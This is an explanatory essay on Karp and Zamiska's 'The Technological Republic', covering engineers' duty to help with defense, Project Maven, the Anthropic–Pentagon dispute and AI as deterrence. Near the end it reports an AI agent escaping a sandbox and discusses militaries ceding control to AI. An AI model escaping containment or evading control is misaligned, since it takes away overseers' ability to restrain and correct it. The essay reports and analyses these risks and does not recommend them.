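# Nicholas Zamiska and "The Technological Republic" on AI and Western hard power

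## Nicholas Zamiska, Alex Karp and how the book came about

Nicholas W. Zamiska is an American lawyer and an executive at Palantir Technologies, which sells data-analysis and artificial intelligence software to armies, intelligence agencies, police forces and businesses. He and Palantir's chief executive, Alexander C. Karp, wrote *The Technological Republic: Hard Power, Soft Belief, and the Future of the West*, published in February 2025. The book is a political treatise by two executives whose company sells much of what it recommends, and they concede in the preface that this makes it "an unusual project for those in the private sector".

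Karp and Zamiska's central claim is that Silicon Valley's software engineers have an "affirmative obligation" to take part in defending the United States and to help work out what the country stands for. They want the industry to shift talent and money from consumer apps to AI for government, and they want government to adopt some of the working habits of software companies. Both changes are meant to preserve the lead that the United States and its allies still have over their adversaries, which Karp and Zamiska consider fragile.

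### Zamiska

Zamiska comes from New York City and graduated from Yale College and Yale Law School. He is Palantir's head of corporate affairs and a lawyer for Karp's office, according to his Penguin Random House author page, *Nicholas W. Zamiska*. On the jacket of the British edition, the publisher calls him Karp's "long-time deputy". He also sits on the board of the Palantir Foundation for Defense Policy & International Affairs and leads its operations, according to *Nicholas Zamiska*, a speaker profile from DLD, which organizes a Munich conference series. A reporter of the same name covered a cluster of bird flu deaths in Indonesia for the Wall Street Journal in *Bird Flu Deaths Checked For Human Transmission* (2006), but the executive's official biographies list no newspaper work, so the reporter may be a different man.

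In September 2025 Zamiska presented the book at the DLD Future Hub in Munich. DLD's video page for the session, *The Technological Republic and the Future of the West*, lists one other speaker, Ludovic Subran, chief investment officer of the insurer Allianz. According to DLD, Zamiska opened with the idea that Silicon Valley had squandered talent and resources on "the trivial and ephemeral" while neglecting problems that could define the future of civilization. The quoted phrase comes from the book's preface, so the talk, or at least its opening, doesn't help distinguish Zamiska's views from Karp's.

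Karp and Zamiska describe the book as the product of a conversation that lasted nearly a decade. Both signed the preface with their initials, but they do not say there who drafted what. Readers have tended to give Karp most of the credit. In a blurb printed at the front, the columnist David Ignatius wrote of "Alex Karp's book" and mentioned Zamiska as the co-author a few sentences later. Journalists often don't mention Zamiska at all. Nothing in the text supports that division of credit, and the arguments belong to both authors.

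### Karp and Palantir

Karp took an unusual route to the defense industry. He grew up in a far-left household, with a Jewish father and a Black mother, and told Semafor that he had assumed nobody would hire him. After Haverford College and Stanford Law School, he earned a doctorate in social theory at Goethe University in Frankfurt. In 2003 he founded Palantir in Palo Alto, California, with four others, whom The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) names as Peter Thiel, Joe Lonsdale, Stephen Cohen and Nathan Gettings. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, is a libertarian and a prominent backer of right-wing causes. Karp has called himself a Democrat, but former allies in that party now criticize him for supporting President Trump. The company was a response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the CIA was an early investor and a major client.

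Palantir mostly sells software that combines data its customers already hold, or can get, in many separate places. DW's *Palantir* (2026), an explainer from the German public broadcaster, describes the main products. Security agencies use Gotham to assemble information about individuals from public and non-public sources. Its customers include the CIA and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations from the United States. Foundry does similar work for civilian bodies, and the Dutch and Greek governments used it to track the spread of COVID-19. Police in the German states of Hesse and Bavaria run modified versions of Palantir's software. Maven helps armed forces find targets, and it supplied data for numerous airstrikes during the American war against Iran. It grew out of Project Maven, a program that the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyze military imagery with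 AI. Google worked on the program until 2018, when it declined to renew its contract after staff protests, and Palantir took on the work.

### The book's vocabulary

Hard power is the ability to coerce other states by force or the threat of it. Soft power works by persuasion and attraction, when other countries go along because they admire a state's institutions or want what it has. Karp and Zamiska do not dismiss soft power, but they think the West has relied on it too heavily. Karp had already made the point in a 2023 essay, where he wrote that "hard power in this century will be built on software". The title of the book's first part, "The Software Century", comes from the same idea.

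Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the adversary expect that the harm it would suffer in response would outweigh the gain. The state must have the means to do serious harm, and the adversary must know this and believe that the state would use them. A secret weapon therefore deters nobody, and neither does a known weapon that the adversary is sure will never be used. Karp and Zamiska take their account of deterrence from Thomas Schelling, an American economist and game theorist, and they print a remark of his from the 1960s at the front of the book: "The power to hurt is bargaining power."

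AI weapons are weapons and targeting systems that use AI to find, select or attack targets, with widely varying degrees of human control. In some systems, software sifts satellite and drone imagery and proposes targets, and an officer decides whether to strike. In others, a drone could find and attack a target without further orders. When Karp and Zamiska discuss the future, they mostly mean the more autonomous kind, since they expect "unmanned drone swarms and robots" to dominate the battlefield. The uses Karp has listed for Palantir's own software (target selection, mission planning, satellite reconnaissance) are closer to the first kind. An argument for software that helps an analyst read images may not justify a swarm that picks its own targets.

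"Soft belief", from the subtitle, is harder to pin down. It could mean the shared conviction people need in order to build or use hard power. It could equally mean the weak conviction the authors find among Western leaders, many of whom, they write in the preface, are unsure whether they have any firm beliefs. Both readings fit the book, and the ambiguity may well be deliberate.

### From an essay to a book

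The earliest version of the text is a guest essay that the New York Times published on July 25, 2023, under Karp's name alone. In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, Karp (2023) compared the state of AI with that of nuclear physics in the 1940s and argued against a halt to the most advanced systems, including military ones. The position was not new for him, as he had invited employees who disliked Palantir's military contracts to leave earlier that year, according to Fortune (2023). Fortune also reported that he had a financial stake in the outcome, and Karp had acknowledged in the essay that Palantir "has a stake in this debate".

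Much of the essay survives in the book. The remark from Schelling moved from the body of the essay to the front of the book. Karp had discussed a study whose researchers saw "sparks" of general intelligence in OpenAI's GPT-4, and the book's second chapter is titled "Sparks of Intelligence". His complaint that engineers will build advertising algorithms but refuse to write software for the Marines grew into the argument of the opening chapter. His claim that Silicon Valley had not honored its debt to the country became the book's central theme.

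Zamiska's name was on the project by 2024, when he and Karp shared a byline in Time. The magazine's contributors' note, *Alexander C. Karp and Nicholas W. Zamiska*, announced their book for the following year. They dated the preface November 2024. Crown Currency published the American edition on February 18, 2025, and the Bodley Head published the British one. Both are imprints of Penguin Random House.

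Karp and Zamiska ran an excerpt in The Free Press, an American online magazine, in the week of publication. It goes further than the 2023 essay, which had used the wartime atomic bomb program as a historical parallel and ended with a general plea for swift action and closer ties between the state and the technology industry. In the excerpt, they begin with the first nuclear test, in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, and credit American military supremacy with helping to keep the peace since then. They then call on the United States and its allies to launch "a new Manhattan Project" without delay. The magazine's editors introduced the argument as what "Alex" argues.

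The book's other large addition is an entire part on the cultural reasons why engineers avoid military work. In 2023 Karp gave the subject only a few paragraphs, in which he argued that engineers had drifted away from mainstream American opinion and that the West had come to assume it had already won.

### The four parts

The main text runs to a little under 220 pages, in eighteen chapters, and the four parts are of nearly equal length.

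- Part I, "The Software Century", contains the military argument. Karp and Zamiska say that a gifted generation of engineers has lost any sense of national purpose, and that the Department of Defense has to turn from an institution built for conventional war into one that can design, build and buy AI weapons.
- Part II, "The Hollowing Out of the American Mind", is the explanation of how that came about. The authors trace it to the 1960s and 1970s, when critics took apart the older idea of an American or Western identity. They think the attack on privilege was justified but that nobody put a new common identity in its place, and that the consumer market filled the gap.
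- Part III, "The Engineering Mindset", describes how Palantir and companies like it organize themselves. The material includes honeybee swarms, flocks of starlings, improvisational theater and the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity.
- Part IV, "Rebuilding the Technological Republic", turns to renewal, the side of the book that the preface describes as the reinvention of a national project. Its chapters have titles such as "Piety and Its Price" and "The Next Thousand Years".

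Part III uses Palantir as part of the book's evidence, which is unusual in a work of political theory. Karp and Zamiska are explicit about this in the preface, where they describe the company's software and its use in the world as the action, and the book as a first attempt at the theory.

### Reception

The publisher collected six advance endorsements, from the retired Marine general James Mattis, the JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon, the historian Niall Ferguson, the biographer Walter Isaacson, the former NATO secretary general Anders Fogh Rasmussen and Ignatius. The list gives a fair idea of the circles that welcomed the book. Ferguson called it a "stirring manifesto" and embraced the idea of a new Manhattan Project. Dimon was more restrained, calling it "provocative and insightful", and Mattis allowed that readers might not agree with every observation. Publishers solicit such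 praise, so it counts for less than a review. DLD describes the book as a best-seller.

Some independent critics were much harsher. John Ganz wrote a hostile review for Bloomberg. In *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren’t Just Greedy—They’re Bloodthirsty*, published in The Nation a month after the book came out, Hartung (2025) accepted the call for a common national purpose but rejected the one the book proposes, describing it as "a supposedly more efficient way to build killing machines".

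The book reached its largest audience fourteen months later, in a much shorter form. On April 18, 2026, Palantir posted a 22-point summary on its official X account, and newspapers soon called it the company's manifesto. The post had drawn 32 million views by April 22, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in the Fortune article *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*. Views measure how often the post appeared on people's screens, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people read it to the end or agreed with it.

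The summary opens with Silicon Valley's "moral debt" to the country and goes on to AI weapons, but it ranges well beyond technology. It proposes that the United States consider moving away from its all-volunteer military, so that more people share the risk of war. It also proposes that public servants earn competitive salaries, that Germany and Japan rearm, and that technology companies help fight violent crime. DW also picked out some points that fit less easily with the company's reputation, including advice to pause rather than celebrate when an enemy is defeated.

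The most disputed claim was that some cultures have proved "middling, and worse, regressive and harmful". Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that it came from a contractor that had worked for ICE since 2011 and had won a $30 million contract in 2025, without competitive bidding, to build a platform that identifies noncitizens and tracks deportations. The change of author mattered here because two executives had published the book under their own names, and now a listed company with government customers on several continents was presenting the same opinions as its own.

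European commentators reacted most sharply. The Dutch political scientist Cas Mudde called the post "technofascism" and, as DW reported, urged European governments and companies to stop doing business with Palantir. A critique from the NATO Defense College Foundation (2026) that July focused more on the company's position than on its opinions, so it would apply even if all 22 points were unobjectionable. According to the critique, when a country's defense depends on proprietary code, which the supplier keeps secret and updates continually, control over the use of force begins to pass from ministries and parliaments to the supplier's boardroom.

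## Whether engineers owe the state their help with defense

The military argument of the book rests on a claim about gratitude. In the first chapter, Karp and Zamiska write that the technology sector has an obligation "to support the state that made its rise possible". They don't set out the reasoning formally, but it has four steps:

1. The American state, and its military in particular, made Silicon Valley possible.
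2. The engineers who work there today live under that military's protection.
3. People who benefit in these ways owe support in return.
4. The "engineering elite" therefore has a duty to help defend the nation.

Karp and Zamiska give a good deal of history to support their claim about Silicon Valley's origins. They say much less about why receiving a benefit creates an obligation, which is the point an unwilling engineer would dispute.

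### The lost partnership

In November 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt wrote to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development. Roosevelt called the use of science for military ends a "unique experiment" and saw no reason its lessons could not be useful in peacetime. Karp and Zamiska treat the letter as the blueprint for the following decades, when public money supported private engineering. Fairchild Camera and Instrument Corporation, whose semiconductor division started in Mountain View, built reconnaissance equipment for the CIA's spy satellites from the late 1950s. For a time after the war, factories in Santa Clara County produced all of the Navy's ballistic missiles. Lockheed, Westinghouse, Ford Aerospace and United Technologies employed thousands of people making weapons in Silicon Valley into the 1990s.

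The military also funded research with no immediate use. The Air Force supported the psychologist Joseph Licklider while he wrote "Man-Computer Symbiosis", a 1960 paper on how people and computers might think together. Two years later he joined the Pentagon research agency now known as DARPA, which later developed forerunners of the internet and satellite navigation.

Then the partnership lapsed. Later founders raised enormous sums for photo-sharing apps, social media and food delivery, and came to see government as an obstacle. Karp and Zamiska partly blame the state, which cut back its own innovation and ran agencies so dysfunctional that start-ups could hardly get in. They put more of the blame on a change in engineers' outlook, which they trace to the culture of the 1960s and after.

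The history is good evidence that the military helped build Silicon Valley, but it doesn't show that a debt remains. The Navy paid Lockheed for its missiles, and a supplier who has delivered the goods doesn't normally owe the customer anything more. Licklider's research fits the idea of a debt better, because internet companies later grew rich on public work they hadn't paid for. Roosevelt's letter is odd evidence for a duty to help with defense. By Karp and Zamiska's own account, he wanted to turn wartime science toward public health and national welfare, and Bush's problem was how to get the physicists back to civilian work.

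### Project Maven

The book's main example of engineers refusing defense work is the protest at Google over Project Maven. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that the program analyzed drone footage and that the results could have improved the targeting of drone strikes. In the Free Press excerpt, Karp and Zamiska describe Maven as a system for analyzing reconnaissance imagery "to aid special forces operations" and do not mention drone strikes.

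Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They also argued that Google's history, its "Don't Be Evil" motto and its billions of users set it apart from other companies (reprinted in Common Dreams, 2018). Most of those users are not Americans, so the employees were claiming obligations to people whom Karp and Zamiska's argument leaves out.

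Karp and Zamiska date the employees' letter to February 2018 and say that Google announced a pause two months later. Other reporting puts both events later. The technology news site Gizmodo revealed Google's role in March, according to Fortune (2018), and Common Dreams wrote on April 4 that the letter had come weeks after those reports. Shane and Wakabayashi found it still circulating that day, with more than 3,100 signatures. About a dozen employees were resigning in mid-May. Nolan (2026) writes in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google declined to renew the contract after the resignations. The letter therefore dates from March or early April, and the decision from mid-May at the earliest. The two-month gap may be about right, and Karp and Zamiska quote the letter accurately.

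Palantir's part in Maven has since grown. In May 2024 the company won a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System, its version of the software, to thousands of users at five of the military's combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 the system had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said that month that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

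Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says one person can now plan 1,000 strikes for a single day in four hours, a task that once took 50 people two weeks. He gave the figures in a television interview covered by Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, and added that AI does not pick the targets. Four hours for 1,000 strikes is about 14 seconds each, so any careful human judgment has to happen before or after the planning.

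After Google withdrew from Project Maven, the program continued with another supplier. Engineers who object to the work might find that discouraging, but it also weakens the case that each engineer has a duty to help. If another company will do the work, one person's refusal does the country little harm. The argument holds only if so many engineers refuse that nobody competent is left, and Palantir's own success with Maven is evidence against that.

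In Karp and Zamiska's two other cases, companies went ahead with military work despite opposition. In 2019 Microsoft employees objected to a contract to supply soldiers with virtual headsets, writing that they "did not sign up to develop weapons". Microsoft kept the contract, and Anduril, a defense start-up, took over the program in February 2025. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, then relaxed the ban in early 2024. Protesters gathered outside its San Francisco office to demand that it stop working with the Pentagon. Karp and Zamiska's source for the protest is a link to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, so the protest is weak evidence of what engineers think.

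### Who the creditor is

If Silicon Valley owes a debt for the Pentagon's funding, it owes it to the public, whose taxes the Pentagon spent on their behalf and who want many things besides weapons. Karp and Zamiska partly accept this, since they list medical breakthroughs and education reform beside military advances as work that the industry neglected. By that standard, an engineer who leaves an advertising company to work on cancer drugs has met that obligation.

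Even if engineers owe the state a general debt, Karp and Zamiska need to show why they should repay it by helping with defense in particular. That requires showing that security is the most urgent need and that too few capable people are working on it. They argue this, partly on the ground that adversaries will build AI weapons anyway. But the duty then rests on the urgency of the need, so it would be much the same if Fairchild had never built anything for the CIA.

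The appeal to protection doesn't single out engineers, because the military protects everyone in the country and most people do their share by paying taxes. Karp and Zamiska complain that engineers enjoy the American security umbrella "but are responsible for none of its costs". Taken literally, that is false, since engineers pay taxes too. Karp and Zamiska seem to mean a more personal burden, because they also say that many engineers have never met anyone who served. Engineers do differ from other people in what they can build. That may well be a reason to ask more of them, but it is based on ability rather than gratitude, and it would apply equally to a gifted programmer in an industry that never received Pentagon money.

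Karp and Zamiska also do too little to distinguish what companies owe from what individuals owe. They assign the obligation to "the technology sector" in one place and to the "engineering elite" in another. A company that grew out of public research may owe the state something, perhaps a willingness to bid for its contracts, but that doesn't mean each employee owes the state their labor.

### Refusing on grounds of conscience

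Karp and Zamiska are impatient with engineers who object to military work on principle. They write that pacifism appeals to people because it spares them difficult trade-offs, and they find it ironic that opponents of military work enjoy a peace that rests on "that same military's credible threat of force". This is a fair point against someone who wants the safety while abolishing the army, but it doesn't answer an engineer who accepts the need for armed forces and objects to a particular weapon or war. Even under conscription, when the state's claim on its citizens is strongest, American law has let conscientious objectors do other kinds of service, although the army protected them too.

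The American Conservative's *Battle Hymn of the Technological Republic* (2025), a review that favors cooperation between technology companies and the Pentagon, finds the same gap. The reviewer complains that the book treats opposition to America's role as the world's policeman as a way to avoid hard choices, as if no one could oppose it on principle. But the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan gave people good reasons to oppose that role, and the reviewer found that the book offers no meaningful criticism of the officials who led the country into them.

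The review opens with the British upper classes in 1914, whose sons volunteered in large numbers. Officers were almost 50 percent more likely to be killed than the men in the ranks. The reviewer thinks Karp and Zamiska have learned the right lesson from elites who had a personal stake in their country's survival. But the comparison is awkward for them because a British officer led his men out of the trench, whereas an engineer who writes targeting software in California earns a good salary and takes no such risk. Palantir partly answers this objection in its 22-point summary, where it expresses doubts about the all-volunteer military. The reviewer's other point is harder to answer. Britain's elite sacrificed themselves in a war that the reviewer considers an avoidable catastrophe, so the value of being willing to serve depends on the cause.

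Karp and Zamiska leave more room for dissent than their remarks on pacifism suggest. In the preface they say that people who build important technology "have a responsibility to expose and defend their views", and they criticize leaders who keep quiet for fear of punishment. The Google employees signed a statement of their belief, and some gave up their jobs for it. Even if they were wrong about Maven, it is hard to accuse them of believing in nothing.

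### Whether the industry still refuses

The book appeared as the industry was changing. Karp and Zamiska wrote that it was "not clear" whether the companies building large language models would allow military use, though they conceded in the excerpt that pockets of support for defense work had emerged. In February 2025, the month of publication, Google removed from its website a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, adopted after the Maven protest. That July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

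Nolan reported that by May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to let the military use their AI in classified systems for any lawful purpose. Nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing their company's deal, and the number later reached about a thousand. Management told staff that Google "proudly" works with the military. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's position and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists employees had used to organize.

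OpenAI had more trouble with its Pentagon deal, which led to a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for an agreement that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it, but OpenAI still supplies the Pentagon. Karp and Zamiska's complaint therefore still applies to many engineers, though no longer to the companies that employ them.

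### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic is the exception, and an odd one, because it had been deeply involved in defense. Claude was part of Palantir's Maven Smart System. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's research, has said that the department relied solely on Claude and called that a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

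Anthropic and the Defense Department quarreled over two limits on the use of Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeals ruling. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, meaning a product whose presence in military systems could endanger national security. Three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

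The Pentagon argues that the law, not a supplier's contract, should set the limits on military force. A commander can also hardly depend on software that its maker might alter during a war. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block national security work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

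Anthropic argues that lawful use is too loose a standard for these two purposes. Legal experts told Nolan that the government may buy personal data from commercial brokers and feed it to AI systems, which in practice amounts to legal mass surveillance of Americans. Google's softer contract terms secure little. They state that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts say they do not bind the Pentagon to comply. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, read the contract as also requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that hinder the government.

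Palantir sided with the Pentagon, its customer. In October Sankar said that the department had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations, and he blamed much of the fear of AI on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement he called a "doomsday cult". Stan also reported that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as models whose weights are free to download.

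In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Erik Torenberg (2026) of the venture capital firm a16z defends the Pentagon's position by imagining that a private company, the McBombalds Corporation, built the atomic bomb in 1945. President Truman wants to buy two. The company offers him either a demonstration over an uninhabited area or a bomb with a switch that disarms it near any population center. It keeps its own arsenal, with full power to disable the switch. Torenberg admits that the right response isn't obvious, but he thinks anyone who backs the company must explain why it deserves that power more than an elected government does.

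The story is persuasive about the arsenal, since few people would want a company's board to hold the only atomic bombs in the world. But even if a company has no right to keep such weapons, it may still have every right to decline a sale. The comparison also depends on a monopoly, because Truman had no other supplier. The Pentagon did have alternatives. Michael estimates that it had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models by September, and it had moved its Maven work months earlier. If Sankar is right that the change had no operational effect, the refusal did not put the country in much danger.

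The courts have not settled the matter, partly because the Pentagon acted under two laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one supply chain risk designation as "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude but not to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, so the Pentagon can still bar Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it. Neither ruling obliges a company to supply the military on the military's terms. If engineers have the duty Karp and Zamiska describe, it is a moral one, though a company that declines can lose a great deal of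 business.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

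## AI weapons as the next deterrent

Karp and Zamiska also argue that the West needs AI weapons for deterrence. They say that American military supremacy, based partly on nuclear weapons, has helped keep the great powers from fighting one another since 1945, and that AI is now becoming the basis of deterrence. In their view, adversaries will build AI weapons whatever the West does, and will punish it for hesitating. They therefore want the United States and its allies to launch a new Manhattan Project with the technology industry to build military AI. Palantir's 22-point summary repeats the claim that AI will replace nuclear weapons as the basis of deterrence.

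The claim about adversaries is the best supported of these, and the claim that AI is replacing nuclear weapons is the weakest. Even if all the claims are true, they make a case for building AI weapons but not for trying to monopolize them.

### Schelling on coercion

Thomas Schelling distinguished between taking something by force and making someone give it up. An army can storm a hill without the defenders' cooperation, but a threat to hurt another state works only if that state decides to avoid the pain. Such a threat is most successful when nobody has to carry it out. Schelling made this point when he wrote "The power to hurt is bargaining power", and Karp also quotes his condition that "to be coercive, violence has to be anticipated". In an excerpt in Semafor, Karp and Zamiska praise Schelling for separating the moral from the strategic. They think many young engineers attribute their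 safety to the justice of the American cause, when it depends on relative power.

The effects of software are harder to anticipate than those of a nuclear bomb, which the whole world saw at Hiroshima. A state can display a drone swarm at an exercise, but if it reveals a flaw it has found in a rival's computer networks, the rival will fix it. The uses Karp lists for Palantir's software also have more to do with winning battles than with inflicting pain. They can still deter an attacker who expects to lose, which strategists call deterrence by denial. This is a respectable basis for defense policy, but it isn't how nuclear weapons deter, and Schelling's remark about the power to hurt gives it little direct support.

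Schelling also thought that a threat must come with an assurance, since an enemy who expects to suffer either way has no reason to comply. He and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants and can cooperate to make one less likely. Karp and Zamiska could accept this argument and still want AI weapons, but it is hard to reconcile with their impatience with restraint.

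### Supremacy and the long peace

Karp and Zamiska write of "nearly a century of some version of peace", although 1945 was only about eighty years ago. They are otherwise careful here, saying it would be unreasonable to give a single weapon all the credit and claiming only that American supremacy helped.

But for most of that time the United States did not have nuclear supremacy. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and eventually each side could destroy the other. In 1972 the two governments even agreed to preserve this mutual vulnerability by limiting their missile defenses, as AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The Cold War is therefore better evidence for peace through mutual vulnerability than for peace through one side's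 superiority. Hartung doubts even that, and thinks the world has avoided nuclear war "as much thanks to luck as design".

### Whether AI can replace the bomb

"The atomic age is now coming to a close," Karp and Zamiska write. They expect aircraft carriers and fighter jets to become secondary to software, and drone swarms to kill at a fraction of the cost of conventional weapons.

The war against Iran was an early test. The Pentagon said that it struck more than 2,000 targets in four days, with Palantir's Maven as its main targeting software. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerated what AI contributed. He also points out that Iran still closed the Strait of Hormuz, mostly with threats and a small number of drone strikes and mines. Meanwhile, the United States used up munitions that will take many months to replace.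 Karp and Zamiska could reply that the shortage proves their point, because cheap autonomous drones would be easier to replace than precision missiles. They may well be right, but the ability to find and hit targets quickly did not give Washington enough bargaining power to keep the strait open.

The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, expects advanced AI to accelerate and distort nuclear deterrence without erasing it. AI might help a navy find submarines that carry nuclear missiles, which would make a country doubt that it could retaliate after an attack. It might also help hide them, for example by making underwater drones imitate the submarines' signatures. Both uses would make the nuclear balance harder to judge, and the institute warns that machines could escalate a crisis faster than people can intervene.

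AI is also harder for a rival to detect than the bomb. In 1949 British and American aircraft collected radioactive evidence of a Soviet bomb on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still didn't want to believe it. The Modern War Institute doubts that any equivalent will reveal the arrival of a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people in every field. A government could rush because it overestimates a rival, or learn too late that it underestimated one.

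Verification is difficult for the same reason, but not hopeless. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who studies autonomous weapons, told a Carnegie Council podcast that advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium and enriched uranium. One company in Taiwan makes them, using technology from only three countries, so governments could control who trains the largest models. Scharre says chip controls would not affect about 99 percent of AI applications, which he considers an advantage, but a drone that recognizes tanks could probably escape the controls too.

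Private companies develop most AI, and some publish their models for anyone to download, so it can spread faster than nuclear weapons technology did. Armies may still take years to use it well. AI also poses a different kind of accident risk from nuclear weapons, which have no aims of their own. The makers of an advanced AI have to ensure that its aims match theirs, a problem for which the Modern War Institute finds no counterpart in the nuclear age.

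### The budget example

Karp and Zamiska cite the budget as evidence that America is hesitating. The Defense Department requested $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, out of a proposed $886 billion for defense, which is 0.2 percent. The arithmetic is right, but the percentage depends on what counts as AI. The news report they link to covered a request of more than $3 billion for AI together with a program to connect the services' sensors and weapons, or at least 0.34 percent. Around the same time, Scharre cited independent estimates of about 1 percent, or nearly $9 billion of the same budget. All these figures predate the "AI acceleration strategy" that Hegseth announced in January 2026, so they apply to the Pentagon that the book criticized and may be a poor guide to the present one.

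Scharre draws a different lesson from the low share. He told the Carnegie Council that 1 percent "is not an arms race", whatever defense officials say. Karp and Zamiska would agree that AI wasn't a priority, since that is their complaint. But the figure covers only the United States, so without a Chinese figure for comparison, it can't show that the country is falling behind.

It is also a poor measure of effort, because private companies now pay for most of the research. According to Scharre, the Defense Department's share of the world's research spending fell from 36 percent in 1960 to 3 percent. Klare (2025) notes in *Trump's AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment* that five American technology companies expected to spend $320 billion on construction in 2025. The original Manhattan Project had to create an industry, whereas the Pentagon can now buy from an existing one, but it buys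 slowly and doesn't always know how to use what it buys. These problems support the book's complaints about bureaucracy better than they support the case for a new Manhattan Project.

### What Karp says about the risks

Karp addresses the dangers of AI most directly in his 2023 essay. He begins with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer later told a government panel that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about it afterward. After Hiroshima he said that physicists had "known sin". Karp believes computing has reached a similar point, where people must decide whether to restrain the most advanced AI or keep building something they don't fully understand.

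Karp takes the worries about AI seriously, up to a point. He mentions an open letter with more than 33,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, and an article in Time that predicted a too-powerful AI would kill everyone on Earth. He writes that such concerns are "not unjustified" because software can enable lethal weapons and combining weapons with autonomous software is risky. The writer in Time instead feared an AI that nobody could stop, and Karp does not answer that fear.

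Karp rejects a pause because he suspects that the Silicon Valley elites who want one distrust the public's ability to weigh the risks, and because he is sure that America's adversaries "will proceed". He wants engineers and regulators to build "moats and guardrails" around AI's ability to connect itself to electrical grids, defense and intelligence networks, and air traffic control. He also wants systems that let people and algorithms work together, so that the machine "remains subordinate to its creator".

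Barriers of this kind are a sensible precaution, since a program that can't reach the power grid can't shut it down. They would also limit the damage from ordinary software faults. But they protect people only as long as the system can't find a way through, and Karp does not say how to keep a machine subordinate if its own makers can't control it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed training environment.

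The barriers also conflict with the rest of the program, because armies want to put AI in their defense networks. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how people could lose control without a dramatic revolt. A military automates one task after another, each for a good reason, until no government dares to remove the AI because a force without it would lose. Hartung quotes a former Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, on the pressure to take people out of decisions: "If you have a human in the loop, you will lose."

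Karp answers that people should not give up building "sharp tools" just because someone might turn those tools on them. This is reasonable if the danger is that an enemy steals or misuses the tool, but people who worry about uncontrolled AI think it might turn on us without anyone directing it.

The history of the atomic bomb supports Karp's argument less than he supposes. He cites Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt as a precedent for swift action, but at that time there was good reason to fear a German bomb. Klare uses the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" for the summer of 1945, when the project's leaders pressed on although Germany had surrendered and the original reason for the race was gone.

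The bomb's designers worried that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of this at three in a million. Their calculations put the danger below that, so the test went ahead. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for a superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would tolerate a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Talk of an arms race affects AI safety mainly by making almost any risk look smaller than the risk of coming second.

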